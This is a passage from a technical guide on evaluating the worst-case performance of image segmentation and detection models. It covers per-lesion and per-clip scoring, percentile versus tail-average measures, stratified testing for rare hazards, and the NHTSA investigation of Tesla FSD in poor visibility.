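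Groups can also be individual people. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026) tests image classifiers under blur, exposure changes, compression and blocked-out areas. It calculates accuracy for each participant before averaging, so participants count equally however many images they have. A tester could sort those accuracies instead of averaging them.

For video, the natural group is a clip. Suppose a detector is tested on 20 clips of 50 frames, each with one pedestrian in view throughout, and misses the pedestrian in 50 of the 1,000 frames. If the misses are scattered, two or three to a clip, software that follows objects from frame to frame can probably keep track of the pedestrian. If all 50 are in one clip, the car never detects that pedestrian. The error rate per frame is 5% in both cases, but accuracy on the worst clip is 94% in the first and 0% in the second.

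### The tail within an image

Some well-known measures already contain a percentile, but only over the points or pixels inside one image. The main example is the Hausdorff distance, which compares the predicted outline of an organ with the true one. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A larger value is worse, and a single badly placed point determines it.

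For that reason, many medical papers report HD95, which uses the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend it when stray points should be disregarded, for instance because one wrongly annotated pixel could ruin the score. Benchmarks for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, may similarly report the 95th percentile of an image's pixel errors. In a two-megapixel image, the 5% of pixels with the largest errors amount to about 100,000 pixels, enough to cover a hundred of the small cars in Mapillary Vistas.

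An average HD95 of 4 mm over 200 patients therefore describes the near-worst error along the outline for a typical patient. It does not show whether a few patients had errors of 40 mm. To find out, the tester has to sort the patients by HD95 and look at the highest values.

HD95 also depends on the software used to compute it. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) takes the 95th percentile in each direction and keeps the larger, and warns that pooling the distances from both directions before taking the percentile dilutes errors that occur in one direction. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines HD95 using the pooled distances. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) found that four packages, including MONAI and Google DeepMind's, keep the larger percentile, while three, including MedPy, pool the distances.

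The two definitions can give very different scores. Suppose the true outlines have 1,080 points, and 80 of them surround a small lesion that the model missed, about 40 mm from anything it marked. The model's outline has 1,000 points, all exactly on the true outline of the other lesion. Measured from the true outlines, 7.4% of the distances are about 40 mm, so the 95th percentile is about 40 mm. Measured from the model's outline, all the distances are zero. Keeping the larger percentile gives about 40 mm, but pooling the distances gives a 95th percentile of zero, because only 3.8% of the 2,080 distances are above zero.

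Packages that define a metric the same way can also give different scores. *MeshMetrics* (2025) describes a case in which the Metrics Reloaded package underestimated HD95 by 84.8 mm because it weighted every point on the outline equally, regardless of how much of the outline each point represented.

### Small lesions next to large ones

If the missed lesion in the example had 40 outline points instead of 80, HD95 would be zero under either definition. Overlap scores can also stay high when a model misses a small lesion. In an example from *Every Component Counts* (Jaus, Seibold and colleagues, 2025), the model outlines the two larger of three tumours perfectly and misses the smallest, yet the Dice score is 98%.

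Their remedy, CC-Metrics, scores each lesion separately. It divides the scan into regions, one for each true lesion, by assigning every point to the nearest lesion. It then calculates an ordinary score such as Dice within each region and averages the results. In the example, two regions score 100% and one scores 0%, so the new score, CC-Dice, is about 66%. Wang's group also has to assign false alarms to objects, but does so by the objects' size rather than by nearness.

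Jaus and colleagues trained several networks on two collections of cancer scans. In the first, patients had an average of ten metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere), and the best network scored 67.5% on Dice but 47.4% on CC-Dice. Two of the weaker networks changed places, with UNETR ahead of DynUNet on Dice (41.6% to 33.5%) but behind it on CC-Dice (28.0% to 30.5%). In the second collection, patients had about two tumours each and the two scores were almost identical for every network, so scoring by lesion matters most for patients with many lesions.

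The researchers also considered panoptic quality, an older score that combines detection with overlap. It counts a lesion as found only if the IoU exceeds 0.5. When they shrank a predicted lesion step by step, the score dropped abruptly at that threshold because the remaining prediction counted as a false alarm. It rose again when the prediction disappeared. A model could score better by missing a lesion completely than by marking a third of it, which is the wrong ranking if a doctor would look at anything the model marks.

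CC-Metrics gives every lesion equal weight, on the grounds that a tumour's size and its clinical importance are uncorrelated. As the trucks show, this isn't true for every use. The method is also meant for images in which the distance between neighbouring pixels is constant, which is true of CT scans and satellite pictures but not of street photographs. A scan with no lesions has no regions, so healthy patients need a separate measure. And because CC-Dice is itself an average, a patient with ten lesions, nine perfectly outlined and one missed, still scores 90%. To find the missed lesion, a tester has to keep each region's score and sort the regions by it.

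### Choosing the unit

A good rule is to score the smallest thing whose failure could cause harm by itself. Scoring anything larger lets good results offset the failure, as when a large tumour hides a small one. If the unit is too small, the score counts failures that harm nobody, like those in the slices at the edge of the spleen in Basu's study.

| Unit | When to use it | A suitable score |
|---|---|---|
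| Object | One missed object can do harm, and annotators have marked objects separately | Per-instance IoU, or Dice within each lesion's region |
| Image | A person or machine acts on a single picture, such as one X-ray | IoU for the class that matters |
| Clip | The system combines frames before it acts | Longest run of frames in which the object is missed |
| Patient | Several images or lesions lead to one decision | Whether any lesion that would change the treatment is missed |
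| Journey | The claim is about risk over a period of use | Whether the journey contains a dangerous failure |

If objects aren't marked separately, IoU(i, c) is a fair substitute. Wang and colleagues found that its averages were usually very similar to the per-instance ones. It is weakest in crowded scenes, where one large object can keep the score high even if several small ones are segmented badly.

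When scores for small units are combined into a score for a larger one, how they are combined matters as much as the choice of unit. Averaging a patient's lesion scores is suitable if harm grows with the number of lesions missed. If one missed lesion is enough to change the treatment, the patient's score should be that of the worst-scoring lesion. The same applies to a driving clip in which the car has to react to one pedestrian.

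A dangerous failure that is rare per frame is more common per journey. At ten frames a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 frames. If each frame had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure, about 3.5% of hour-long journeys would contain one. Real failures tend to come in runs, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. For the same rate per frame, runs mean that fewer journeys are affected but each failure lasts longer. The tester therefore can't work out the rate per journey from the rate per frame alone, and has to record whole journeys, or at least whole encounters.

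The unit of scoring should be fixed before anyone sees the results. UNETR beats DynUNet when scored per scan but loses when scored per lesion, so a developer who can choose the unit afterwards can decide which model wins.

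## Choosing a tail measure: percentile, tail average, failure rate or minimum

Once every image (or lesion, or journey) has a score, the tester must summarize the lowest scores in one or two numbers. If someone can say which scores are dangerous, the failure rate is usually the best choice, because expected harm is a weighted sum of failure rates. If nobody can, the tail average is a better default than a percentile, which stays the same however low the scores below it are.

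### One curve, read from either axis

Let F(s) be the share of test images that score s or lower. Plotting F against s gives the cumulative curve, which reaches 1 at the model's highest score. The quantile function Q inverts F, so Q(p) is the lowest score at which F reaches p. The main tail measures can be computed from F and Q.

| Measure | Definition | On n sorted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | Q(0.05) | The score at position 0.05n, rounded up |
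| Failure rate at t | Share of images that score below t | Number of scores below t, divided by n |
| Worst-q% average | Average of Q(p) for p from 0 to q/100 | Mean of the lowest q% of scores |
| Minimum | Lowest score in the test set | The first score |

A failure rate is the share of images that score below a chosen threshold, and a percentile is the score below which a chosen share of images fall. Requiring a 5th percentile of at least 0.5 is therefore the same as requiring that fewer than 5% of images score below 0.5. A developer who publishes either figure gives one point on the cumulative distribution of scores.

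*Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a study of automatic quality checks for dental images, reports how many of 500 cases had a Dice score below each of five thresholds: 110 below 0.60, 145 below 0.65, 187 below 0.70, 241 below 0.75 and 343 below 0.80. The failure rate therefore rises from 22% to 69% when the threshold is raised from 0.60 to 0.80. The same counts also show that the median score is between 0.75 and 0.80.

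The spleen slices that Basu tested have a very different curve. Seven of the 1,051 scored below 0.5 and only one more scored below 0.8, so moving the threshold within that range changes the failure count by at most one. Readers can't tell from a single failure rate which kind of dataset this is, so testers should publish the whole curve. They should preferably enlarge the part that covers the lowest-scoring 10% of images, because seven slices in a thousand are invisible on an ordinary plot.

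Those slices also show how much the measures can differ. The eight lowest scores were 0, 0, 0, 0.08, 0.23, 0.37, 0.44 and 0.54. The minimum is 0, and the seven failures average 0.16. But the 1st and 5th percentiles are both above 0.8, because these eight slices are less than 1% of the set.

### The same percentile at different depths

Suppose two models each process 100 images. Both score 0.80 on 95 of them and do badly on the other five.

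| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Five lowest scores | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39, 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5th percentile | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Failure rate below 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate below 0.3 | 4% | 0% |
| Worst-5% average | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.36 |

X misses two objects completely and barely detects two more, while Y finds part of every object. Both have the same 5th percentile because it depends only on the fifth-lowest score. As with the earlier models A and B, Y is safer only if a complete miss does more harm than a partial one. If a car needs an overlap of 0.5 to react, X and Y are equally dangerous, and the tail average wrongly ranks X as worse.

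The tail average can also hide severe failures. A third model with one complete miss and four scores of 0.475 would have a worst-5% average of 0.38, the same as Y's. Higher scores in the tail offset lower ones, as they do in the ordinary mean, though the tail has fewer of them.

In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to outline 126 parts of the body. One works in three dimensions, and the other, which is faster, works on five neighbouring slices at a time. If a Dice score below 0.7 counts as a failure, the 3D network failed on 10.5% of structures in CT scans and the faster one on 16.3%. These rates exclude structures that a network missed entirely, because the researchers were testing warning signals computed from the predicted region, and a missed structure has no predicted region. The 3D network missed 88 structures entirely and the faster one missed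 75, out of about 25,700 in CT and MRI scans together. The 3D network's clear lead therefore disappears when only complete misses count, though a difference of 13 is too small to rank the networks. A failure rate would barely show these misses even if it included them, since adding the 88 would raise the 3D network's rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### What banks learned from value at risk

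Banks ran into the depth problem before computer vision did. Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile of losses: a portfolio's 95% VaR is a loss that it exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bankers usually call expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) gave a formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise. For a loss L and a tail share a,

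CVaR = the smallest value, over all t, of t + (average of max(L − t, 0)) / a

A bank can keep its VaR low by selling insurance against rare crashes. It collects the premiums, and crashes rarer than the cut-off don't count towards VaR. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses, mainly because VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the cut-off. For losses that follow a bell curve the two figures are almost equal (2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations), so the change matters most for portfolios with fatter tails.

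CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, which means it has the four properties listed in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026). Larger losses never give a lower risk, adding a guaranteed loss of 1 adds 1 to the risk, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and the combined risk of two portfolios is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can violate the last property, subadditivity. Suppose two independent bonds each lose 100 with a probability of 4%. Each has a 95% VaR of zero. The pair loses at least 100 with a probability of 7.8%, so its 95% VaR is 100, and diversifying appears to increase risk. The CVaR is 80 for each bond and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

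The depth argument applies less strongly to image scores, because a score can't fall below 0, while a trading loss can be large enough to bankrupt a bank. The worst-5% average must lie between 0 and the 5th percentile, so it adds almost no information when the 5th percentile is 0.08. It is more informative when the 5th percentile is 0.70, because the images below that could be anything from slightly worse to complete misses.

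Subadditivity matters less, because researchers don't add up test sets the way banks add up portfolios, but it becomes relevant when each image has several scores. Suppose a model misses the pedestrians in four images out of 100 and the cars in four others, and is otherwise perfect. The 5th percentile is 1 for each class. If each image's score is the average of the two, eight images score 0.5 and the 5th percentile is 0.5, so the model passes on each class but may fail on the combined score. The worst-5% average is 0.20 for each class and 0.50 for the combined score. The combined worst-5% average can never be lower than the average of the two classes' figures.

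CVaR's ease of minimisation matters to someone training a model but not to a tester, who only has to sort the scores. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) gives a second interpretation of CVaR that is more useful to testers. In terms of scores, the worst-5% average is the lowest mean that reweighting the test images can produce if no image counts for more than 20 times its normal weight. So if difficult conditions are up to 20 times as common on the road as in the test set, and the model does as well in them as it did in the test, its mean score won't fall below the worst-5% average. This bound doesn't cover conditions missing from the test set.

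### Ties and reversed signs

Some definitions describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR, which gives the wrong value when many losses are tied at the VaR. In a reinforcement learning example from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a program has a safety cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its worst ten runs average 100. The 90% VaR is 0, so averaging all costs at or above it includes every run and gives 10. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this by sorting the runs and averaging exactly the ten with the highest costs.

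The same problem occurs with right-or-wrong scores. If a classifier has a 3% error rate, its 5th-percentile score is 1, so averaging every score at or below that value includes all the inputs and gives 0.97 instead of the correct 0.40 for the worst 5%.

The finance formulas also treat high values as bad. Converting each score S to a loss of 1 − S makes the lowest scores the highest losses, so the formulas can be used. Model X's worst-5% average of 0.11 then becomes a CVaR of 0.89. Papers also use different numbers to label the same tail. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, would label this measure 0.95, the share of images left out, while Tetteh and Fleming would label it 0.05, the share included. *Return Capping* (2025) also uses the share included, but it works with returns, where low values are bad, so its formulas fit scores without conversion.

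Converting scores to losses can change which image a percentile refers to. With 100 images, the 5th percentile of the scores is the fifth-lowest score. By the same rule, the 95th percentile of the losses is the 95th-lowest loss, which belongs to the image with the sixth-lowest score. For model X, the 5th percentile of the scores is 0.40, which corresponds to a loss of 0.60, but the 95th percentile of the losses is 0.20. The difference is usually tiny on a large test set, but a tester should compute both models' figures with the same code.

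### Weighting images by rank

Snell and colleagues write the mean, VaR, CVaR and several other measures as special cases of one formula. Applied to scores, it is

measure = ∫ w(p) Q(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

where the weights w(p) are never negative and add up to 1 over the whole range. Choosing a measure means choosing how much weight goes to each position in the sorted list.

| Measure | Weight w(p) |
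|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere |
| 5th percentile | All of it at p = 0.05 |
| Worst-5% average | 20 up to p = 0.05, then 0 |
| Average from the 1st to the 5th percentile | 25 between p = 0.01 and p = 0.05, 0 elsewhere |

Snell and colleagues suggest the interval measure in the last row for cases where the cutoff for outliers isn't known exactly. If about 1% of a test set has wrong labels, leaving out the lowest 1% of scores keeps those labels from dominating the result. This also removes the worst real failures, so someone should look at the lowest-scoring images before omitting them.

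A measure that weights images by the rank of their scores is coherent if an image never gets less weight than one that scores higher. A percentile breaks this rule because it gives no weight to images below the cut-off. A failure rate isn't rank-based, because it depends on which scores fall below a threshold. Setting that threshold requires knowing which scores are dangerous, so someone who knows only that low scores are worse than high ones has to weight images by rank.

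Wang and colleagues use two measures of this type for each object class. If I images contain the class, the first is

worst-q% average = mean of the k lowest scores, where k = max(1, I × q/100 rounded down)

For q = 1, k is 1 whenever fewer than 200 images contain the class, so the "worst-1% average" is just the class's minimum. For q = 5, this happens below 40 images.

The second measure from Wang's group is the mean of ten average scores, taken over the worst 10% of images, the worst 20%, and so on up to all of them. This gives the worst tenth of the images 29% of the weight, the next tenth 19% and the best tenth 1%. The group recommends the measure for uses where the worst outcomes matter most, but it is rather mild for that purpose because the better half of the images still has 18% of the weight. Models X and Y differ by only 0.04 on it, compared with 0.27 on the worst-5% average. In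 the group's own benchmark, it ranked the 15 networks almost exactly as the plain mean did, whereas the worst-5% average ranked one of them, a UNet, noticeably lower.

*RankSEG-RMA* also mentions the variance of the per-image scores as a measure of robustness. Variance increases with unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, so doing better on easy images can raise it.

### Setting q

Wang and colleagues recommend q = 1 for large datasets such as ADE20K and q = 5 or more for small ones such as DeepGlobe Land, a set of satellite photographs, where the worst 1% contains too few images to give a stable figure. They consider reporting one of the two sufficient.

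Sample size limits how small q can be, but the weighting argument is a better starting point for choosing its value. If a condition makes up 2% of the test set and could make up 20% of some customer's driving, its images might need ten times their normal weight, which corresponds to q = 10. A q of 1 allows for a hundredfold increase, which is very cautious for ordinary weather but perhaps not for a rare disease at a specialist hospital. No value of q helps with a hazard that appears in only one or two test images.

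### Setting the failure threshold

Medical papers published in 2026 define failure differently. Basu counts a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. Gupta and Singla (2026) use the same threshold in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, taking it from earlier research on estimating segmentation quality. Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, also use 0.5 but count a score of exactly 0.5 as a failure. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic failure" only for an IoU below 10%.

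| Source | Images | Counted as a failure | Equivalent on the other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open ultrasound foundation model* | Ultrasound | IoU below 0.10 | Dice 0.18 |
| Basu | CT slices of the spleen | Dice below 0.5 | IoU 0.33 |
| Gupta and Singla | Polyps in the bowel | Dice below 0.5 | IoU 0.33 |
| Dong and colleagues | Lung nodules | Dice of 0.5 or less | IoU 0.33 |
| Hémon and colleagues | 126 structures, CT and MRI | Dice below 0.7 (0.5 as a second check) | IoU 0.54 |
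| *Beyond Ground Truth* | Dental images | Dice below 0.7 | IoU 0.54 |

When the predicted and true regions have the same area, the Dice score is the share of each that overlaps. A score of 0.5 then means that half of the prediction is in the wrong place, and a score of 0.7 means that 30% is. A threshold of 0.5 picks out gross errors, while 0.7 also picks out results that a doctor might accept after redrawing an edge, so the higher threshold suits uses where nobody will correct the prediction.

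Neither number means the same thing for every kind of object. In Hémon's internal tests, the thin segments at the front of the eye had a median Dice below 0.5, so more than half of those outlines would count as failures at the lower threshold. Basu reports that the general-purpose model that failed on 0.7% of spleen slices scored below 0.5 on 78% of microscope images of cell nuclei. A failure rate that high describes the typical image, so it is no longer a tail measure.

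The best basis for a threshold is the consequence of an error, as when engineers work out how far a planner can enlarge a detector's boxes. Where that isn't possible, disagreement between human experts is a reasonable substitute. Siyavashi, Shirzad and Herglotz (2026), in *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation*, studied how far ultrasound video of the prostate can be compressed before a network outlines the gland badly. They set the limit at a mean Dice of 0.84, about three points below the result on uncompressed video, a drop they say is in line with how much human observers differ.

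Human disagreement on single patients supports a limit on each patient's score better than it supports a limit on the mean, since a mean of 0.84 can include patients who score far lower. Siyavashi and colleagues report the 5th percentile beside every mean and describe it as the worst-case patient, but about 15 of the 299 test volumes score at or below it.

Some studies set the threshold at a percentile of the observed scores. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) uses the 25th, 33rd and 50th percentiles for each task. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (2026) calls the lowest-scoring tenth of 1,343 cases failures, and repeats the analysis with the lowest 5% and 20%. A percentile threshold is a sensible way to find out what a model's worst cases have in common. It can't show whether the model is good enough, because with a 10% threshold,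 a tenth of the cases count as failures however much the model improves.

### Measures stuck at zero

Gupta and Singla ran a small, fast network on 1,248 colonoscopy images from four public collections of polyps. On 202 of them (16%), it marked nothing, which scores 0 when a polyp is present. The network's 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles are therefore all 0, as are its averages over the worst 5%, 10% and 15% of images. Even if a new version halved the number of empty outlines, its 5th percentile and worst-5% average would still be 0. The 15 networks that tied at zero on PASCAL Context had the same problem.

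The share of images that score exactly 0 still distinguishes the two versions (16% against 8%) and is easy to understand. A larger q also works, as long as the tail includes some images on which the model found something. Before using either measure, the tester should rule out zeros caused by wrong labels or stray pixels.

### How developers can game each measure

Suppose the developer of model X raises one image's score from 0.40 to 0.60 and changes no others. The 5th percentile rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the failure rate below 0.5 falls from 5% to 4%. The worst-5% average rises only from 0.11 to 0.15, because the four worst images score the same as before.

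| Measure | What it ignores | When it is noisy | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | How bad the images below the cut-off are | When scores near the cut-off are far apart | Improve the images around the cut-off |
| Failure rate | How far a score is from the threshold | When there are few failures | Lift scores from just below the threshold to just above it |
| Tail average | How the total is divided among the worst images | When a few zeros are mixed with moderate scores | Lift the easiest images in the tail and leave the complete misses |
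| Minimum | Every image but one | Nearly always, since one wrong label can decide it | Remove one image |

Padding the test set with easy images improves the first three measures but not the minimum. Adding 100 images on which X scores 0.80 halves its failure rate to 2.5%, raises its 5th percentile to 0.80 and its worst-5% average to 0.46, and leaves its minimum at 0. This resistance to padding is the minimum's main strength. But adding images can lower the minimum and can't raise it, so minimums from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable. The minimum works best on a fixed list of cases, all of which a model must pass, such as forty emergency scenes chosen by safety engineers.

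One-sided counts can also make a model look better than it is. *Open ultrasound foundation model* reports how often its model, SonoBase, scored an IoU above 50% on a case where at least one of two older models had scored below 10%. Both older models scored below 10% on 110 cases, and SonoBase scored above 50% on 90 of these. Such a count leaves out any case where SonoBase scored below 10% and an older model didn't. Readers also need the reverse count to tell which model fails less.

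### Fixing the choice before seeing results

In results from Siyavashi and colleagues, the choice of measure determines which video compression setting passes. One setting of the HEVC format met their limit with a mean Dice of 0.842, while the strongest compression in the newer AV1 format narrowly failed with a mean of 0.838. However, the 5th percentile was lower for HEVC (0.753) than for AV1 (0.759). If the researchers had instead allowed the 5th percentile to fall by 0.03 from its uncompressed value of 0.787, AV1 would have passed and HEVC would have failed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they still determine which setting passes, so someone who chooses the measure after seeing the figures can control the outcome.

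Gupta and Singla decided in advance how they would exclude images and applied the same rules to every model they compared. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization* drew its hypotheses and its estimates from the same cases, so it takes the other honest option and labels its failure analysis exploratory.

Before the first run, a tester should write down one main measure, its q or threshold, and the reason for that value. The tester should also record which rule computes the percentile, whether a score exactly at the threshold is a failure, and how to handle images with empty outlines. Other thresholds can serve as secondary checks, as 0.5 does for Hémon and colleagues. If a model beats another at 0.5 but loses at 0.7, their curves cross between those thresholds, and the developer has to explain why errors on one side of the crossing matter more than those on the other.

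## Getting rare hazards into the test set

Percentiles, tail averages and failure rates describe only the images in the test set. If a hazard is rare there, a model can fail on every example of it and still score respectably.

### Hazards rarer than the percentile

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test images show a hazard, such as a stopped lorry against a low sun. Among the other images, the hundred lowest scores rise in even steps from 0.401 to 0.500. If the model does well on the 20 hazardous images, the 1st percentile (the 100th-lowest score) is 0.50. If it scores zero on all 20, they take the bottom 20 places, and the 1st percentile falls to 0.48, the 80th-lowest score among the other images.

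| Measure | Model handles all 20 hazards | Model scores zero on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Worst-1% average | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Failure rate below 0.3 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0 |

The worst-1% average falls further because 20 zeros replace scores that averaged about 0.49 in a tail of 100 images (0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098). A reader who saw 0.35 instead of 0.45 would probably suspect slightly worse results on difficult images, not that the model misses one hazard completely. An update that raised the other 80 scores in the tail by about 0.12 each would cancel the drop. The worst-5% average can fall by at most 0.04, because the hazards make up only 20 of its 500 images.

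A bigger random sample doesn't solve this. If a hazard occurs in 0.2% of images, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 200 hazardous ones. The 1st percentile will then be the 1,000th-lowest score, and the hazards will fill only a fifth of the places below it. A percentile can drop to zero only when the hazard's share of the test set reaches that percentile. A small random sample may also miss the hazard entirely. A sample of 1,000 images will contain two hazardous ones on average, and none about 14% of the time.

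The minimum does reach zero in the example, but one wrong label would have the same effect.

### Testing each hazard separately

The remedy is to stop relying on chance to supply the hazards:

1. List the hazardous conditions. Crash reports, near misses and the known limits of the sensor are good places to look.
2. Gather images for each condition, by driving when fog is forecast, staging scenes on a closed track, searching old recordings or simulating.
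3. Report the low scores within each condition, or stratum, along with the number of images.
4. If someone needs an overall figure, weight each stratum by how often it occurs in use.

The strata should be specific. "Fog" could mean a light haze over an empty road or a stationary car that becomes visible at 40 metres, and a tester who gathers mostly the first kind will get good scores but learn little about how the model handles the second. Simulated images should have their own stratum, since a model can fail on artificial fog because of how the simulator draws it, or pass because the simulator left out the droplets on the lens.

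For the overall figure, the strata must not overlap, so that their shares add up to 1. The formula is then

overall failure rate = sum over strata of (share of operation × failure rate in the stratum)

Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 ordinary and 500 hazardous images, and hazards make up 0.2% of real operation. The model fails on ten of the ordinary images.

| Failure rate | Model handles all 500 hazards | Model fails on all 500 |
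|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1% | 1% |
| Hazardous images | 0% | 100% |
| All 1,500 images, unweighted | 0.7% | 34% |
| Weighted by real frequency | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The unweighted 34% mostly reflects the decision to collect 500 hazardous images, so it doesn't estimate performance on the road. Weighting corrects this by counting each hazardous image as about 1/250 of an ordinary one, but the resulting failure rate rises by only 0.2 points when the model goes from perfect to useless on hazards. The weighted 5th percentile also barely changes, moving from the 51st-lowest ordinary score to the 49th-lowest.

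So the team has to publish the second row. Weighting by frequency brings back the insensitivity to rare hazards that the extra images were meant to fix. It also leaves out severity. If a failure on a hazardous image does 1,000 times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, expected harm rises about 200-fold from the first column to the second, while the weighted failure rate rises by a fifth.

The second row is also useful because it doesn't depend on knowing how often hazards really occur. If hazards make up 1% of operation instead of 0.2%, the overall rate in the last column becomes 2%, but the model still fails on 100% of the hazards.

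### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which may fail in this kind of stratum. FSD uses only cameras to sense the road, and it steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The investigation covers whether this software works in glare, fog and airborne dust.

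NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 in response to four crash reports, and moved to an engineering analysis, the next stage, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

NHTSA's summary closing the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

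It is still unclear whether the system has a defect. NHTSA writes of an "alleged defect" and of data that "raise concerns" about both the original warning software and a later update. Tesla's own analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. NHTSA's analysis was still open on 6 August 2026, when the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its 24 requests for information (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

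Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate without knowing how often FSD was used in glare, fog or dust. The mileage figures that NHTSA has requested are broken down by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

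A stratified test would report much of what the regulator wants to know. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the warning software, and how many correct warnings, false alarms and misses each version produced. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

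The letter excludes conditions that the car can handle itself, such as ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights deal with. A tester who put all bad weather and darkness into one stratum would therefore mix the conditions the letter covers with others that may be much more common.

Another request concerns whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused more missed hazards. To measure that trade-off, a test set needs harmless foggy scenes as well as dangerous ones. It also needs video clips to show how early a warning comes, because a correct warning half a second before a crash is of little use.

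### What the public datasets contain

Few teams can collect all the bad-weather images they need, so many start with public datasets. The most convenient for segmentation is probably ACDC, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool released in 2021. It pairs each image taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with one of roughly the same place in clear daylight, so a tester can check how much of a low score is due to the conditions rather than the street. The annotators also marked regions where the content was uncertain, which helps testers separate a model's errors from regions that people couldn't identify either.

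MUSES (Brödermann and colleagues, 2024) adds lidar, radar and an event camera, and covers combinations of weather and time of day. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues recorded on winter drives through northern Europe and in a chamber where they could control the density of the fog.

Other datasets focus on unusual objects or events instead of bad weather. CODA (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains street scenes with objects that rarely appear in detectors' training data, and WOD-E2E (2025) contains driving situations that Waymo estimates occur less than 0.03% of the time.

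| Dataset | Size | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 adverse images, each with a clear-weather counterpart | 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow; 1,006 at night |
| MUSES | 2,500 scenes | Clear, fog, rain and snow, by day and by night |
| *Seeing Through Fog* | 12,000 samples from the road, 1,500 from a fog chamber | Fog, snow and rain, with clear weather for comparison |
| CODA | 1,500 scenes | About four unusual objects per scene, from more than 30 categories |
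| WOD-E2E | 4,021 clips, about 12 hours | Rare driving situations, filmed by eight cameras |

None of these has a category for sun glare or airborne dust, two of the three conditions in the Tesla investigation, so a model could do well on all four of ACDC's conditions without ever being tested on sun glare.

Dataset makers also choose the proportion of each condition. A quarter of ACDC's adverse images show snow, which is far too many for Madrid and may be too few for northern Finland in January. An average over the whole dataset therefore doesn't give the failure rate for any particular place, and a tester who wants that rate has to find the local frequencies elsewhere.

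Bad weather alone does not make an image hazardous. In the further crashes that Tesla's responses revealed, FSD failed to keep track of a vehicle ahead, so the relevant images show a vehicle ahead in poor visibility. Selecting them from a dataset of 4,000 images may leave only a few dozen per condition, too few for a stable estimate of a low percentile of the scores.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

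Strata, like the groups in worst-group accuracy, help only if somebody thinks of them beforehand. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a model can do well on the label as a whole while doing badly on one kind that nobody separated out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem hidden stratification.

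Their best-known example uses chest X-rays. They measured how well a model distinguished scans with a collapsed lung from scans without one, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (the usual treatment), and 0.77 for those without one. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, so it was worst on untreated patients, the ones a doctor would most want it to find. A label for drains would have revealed this, but the dataset had none.

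The paper describes three ways to look for such subgroups. An expert can list plausible ones beforehand and label the test set for them, which is reliable but slow. Someone can look through the model's errors for a common feature. A program can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates.

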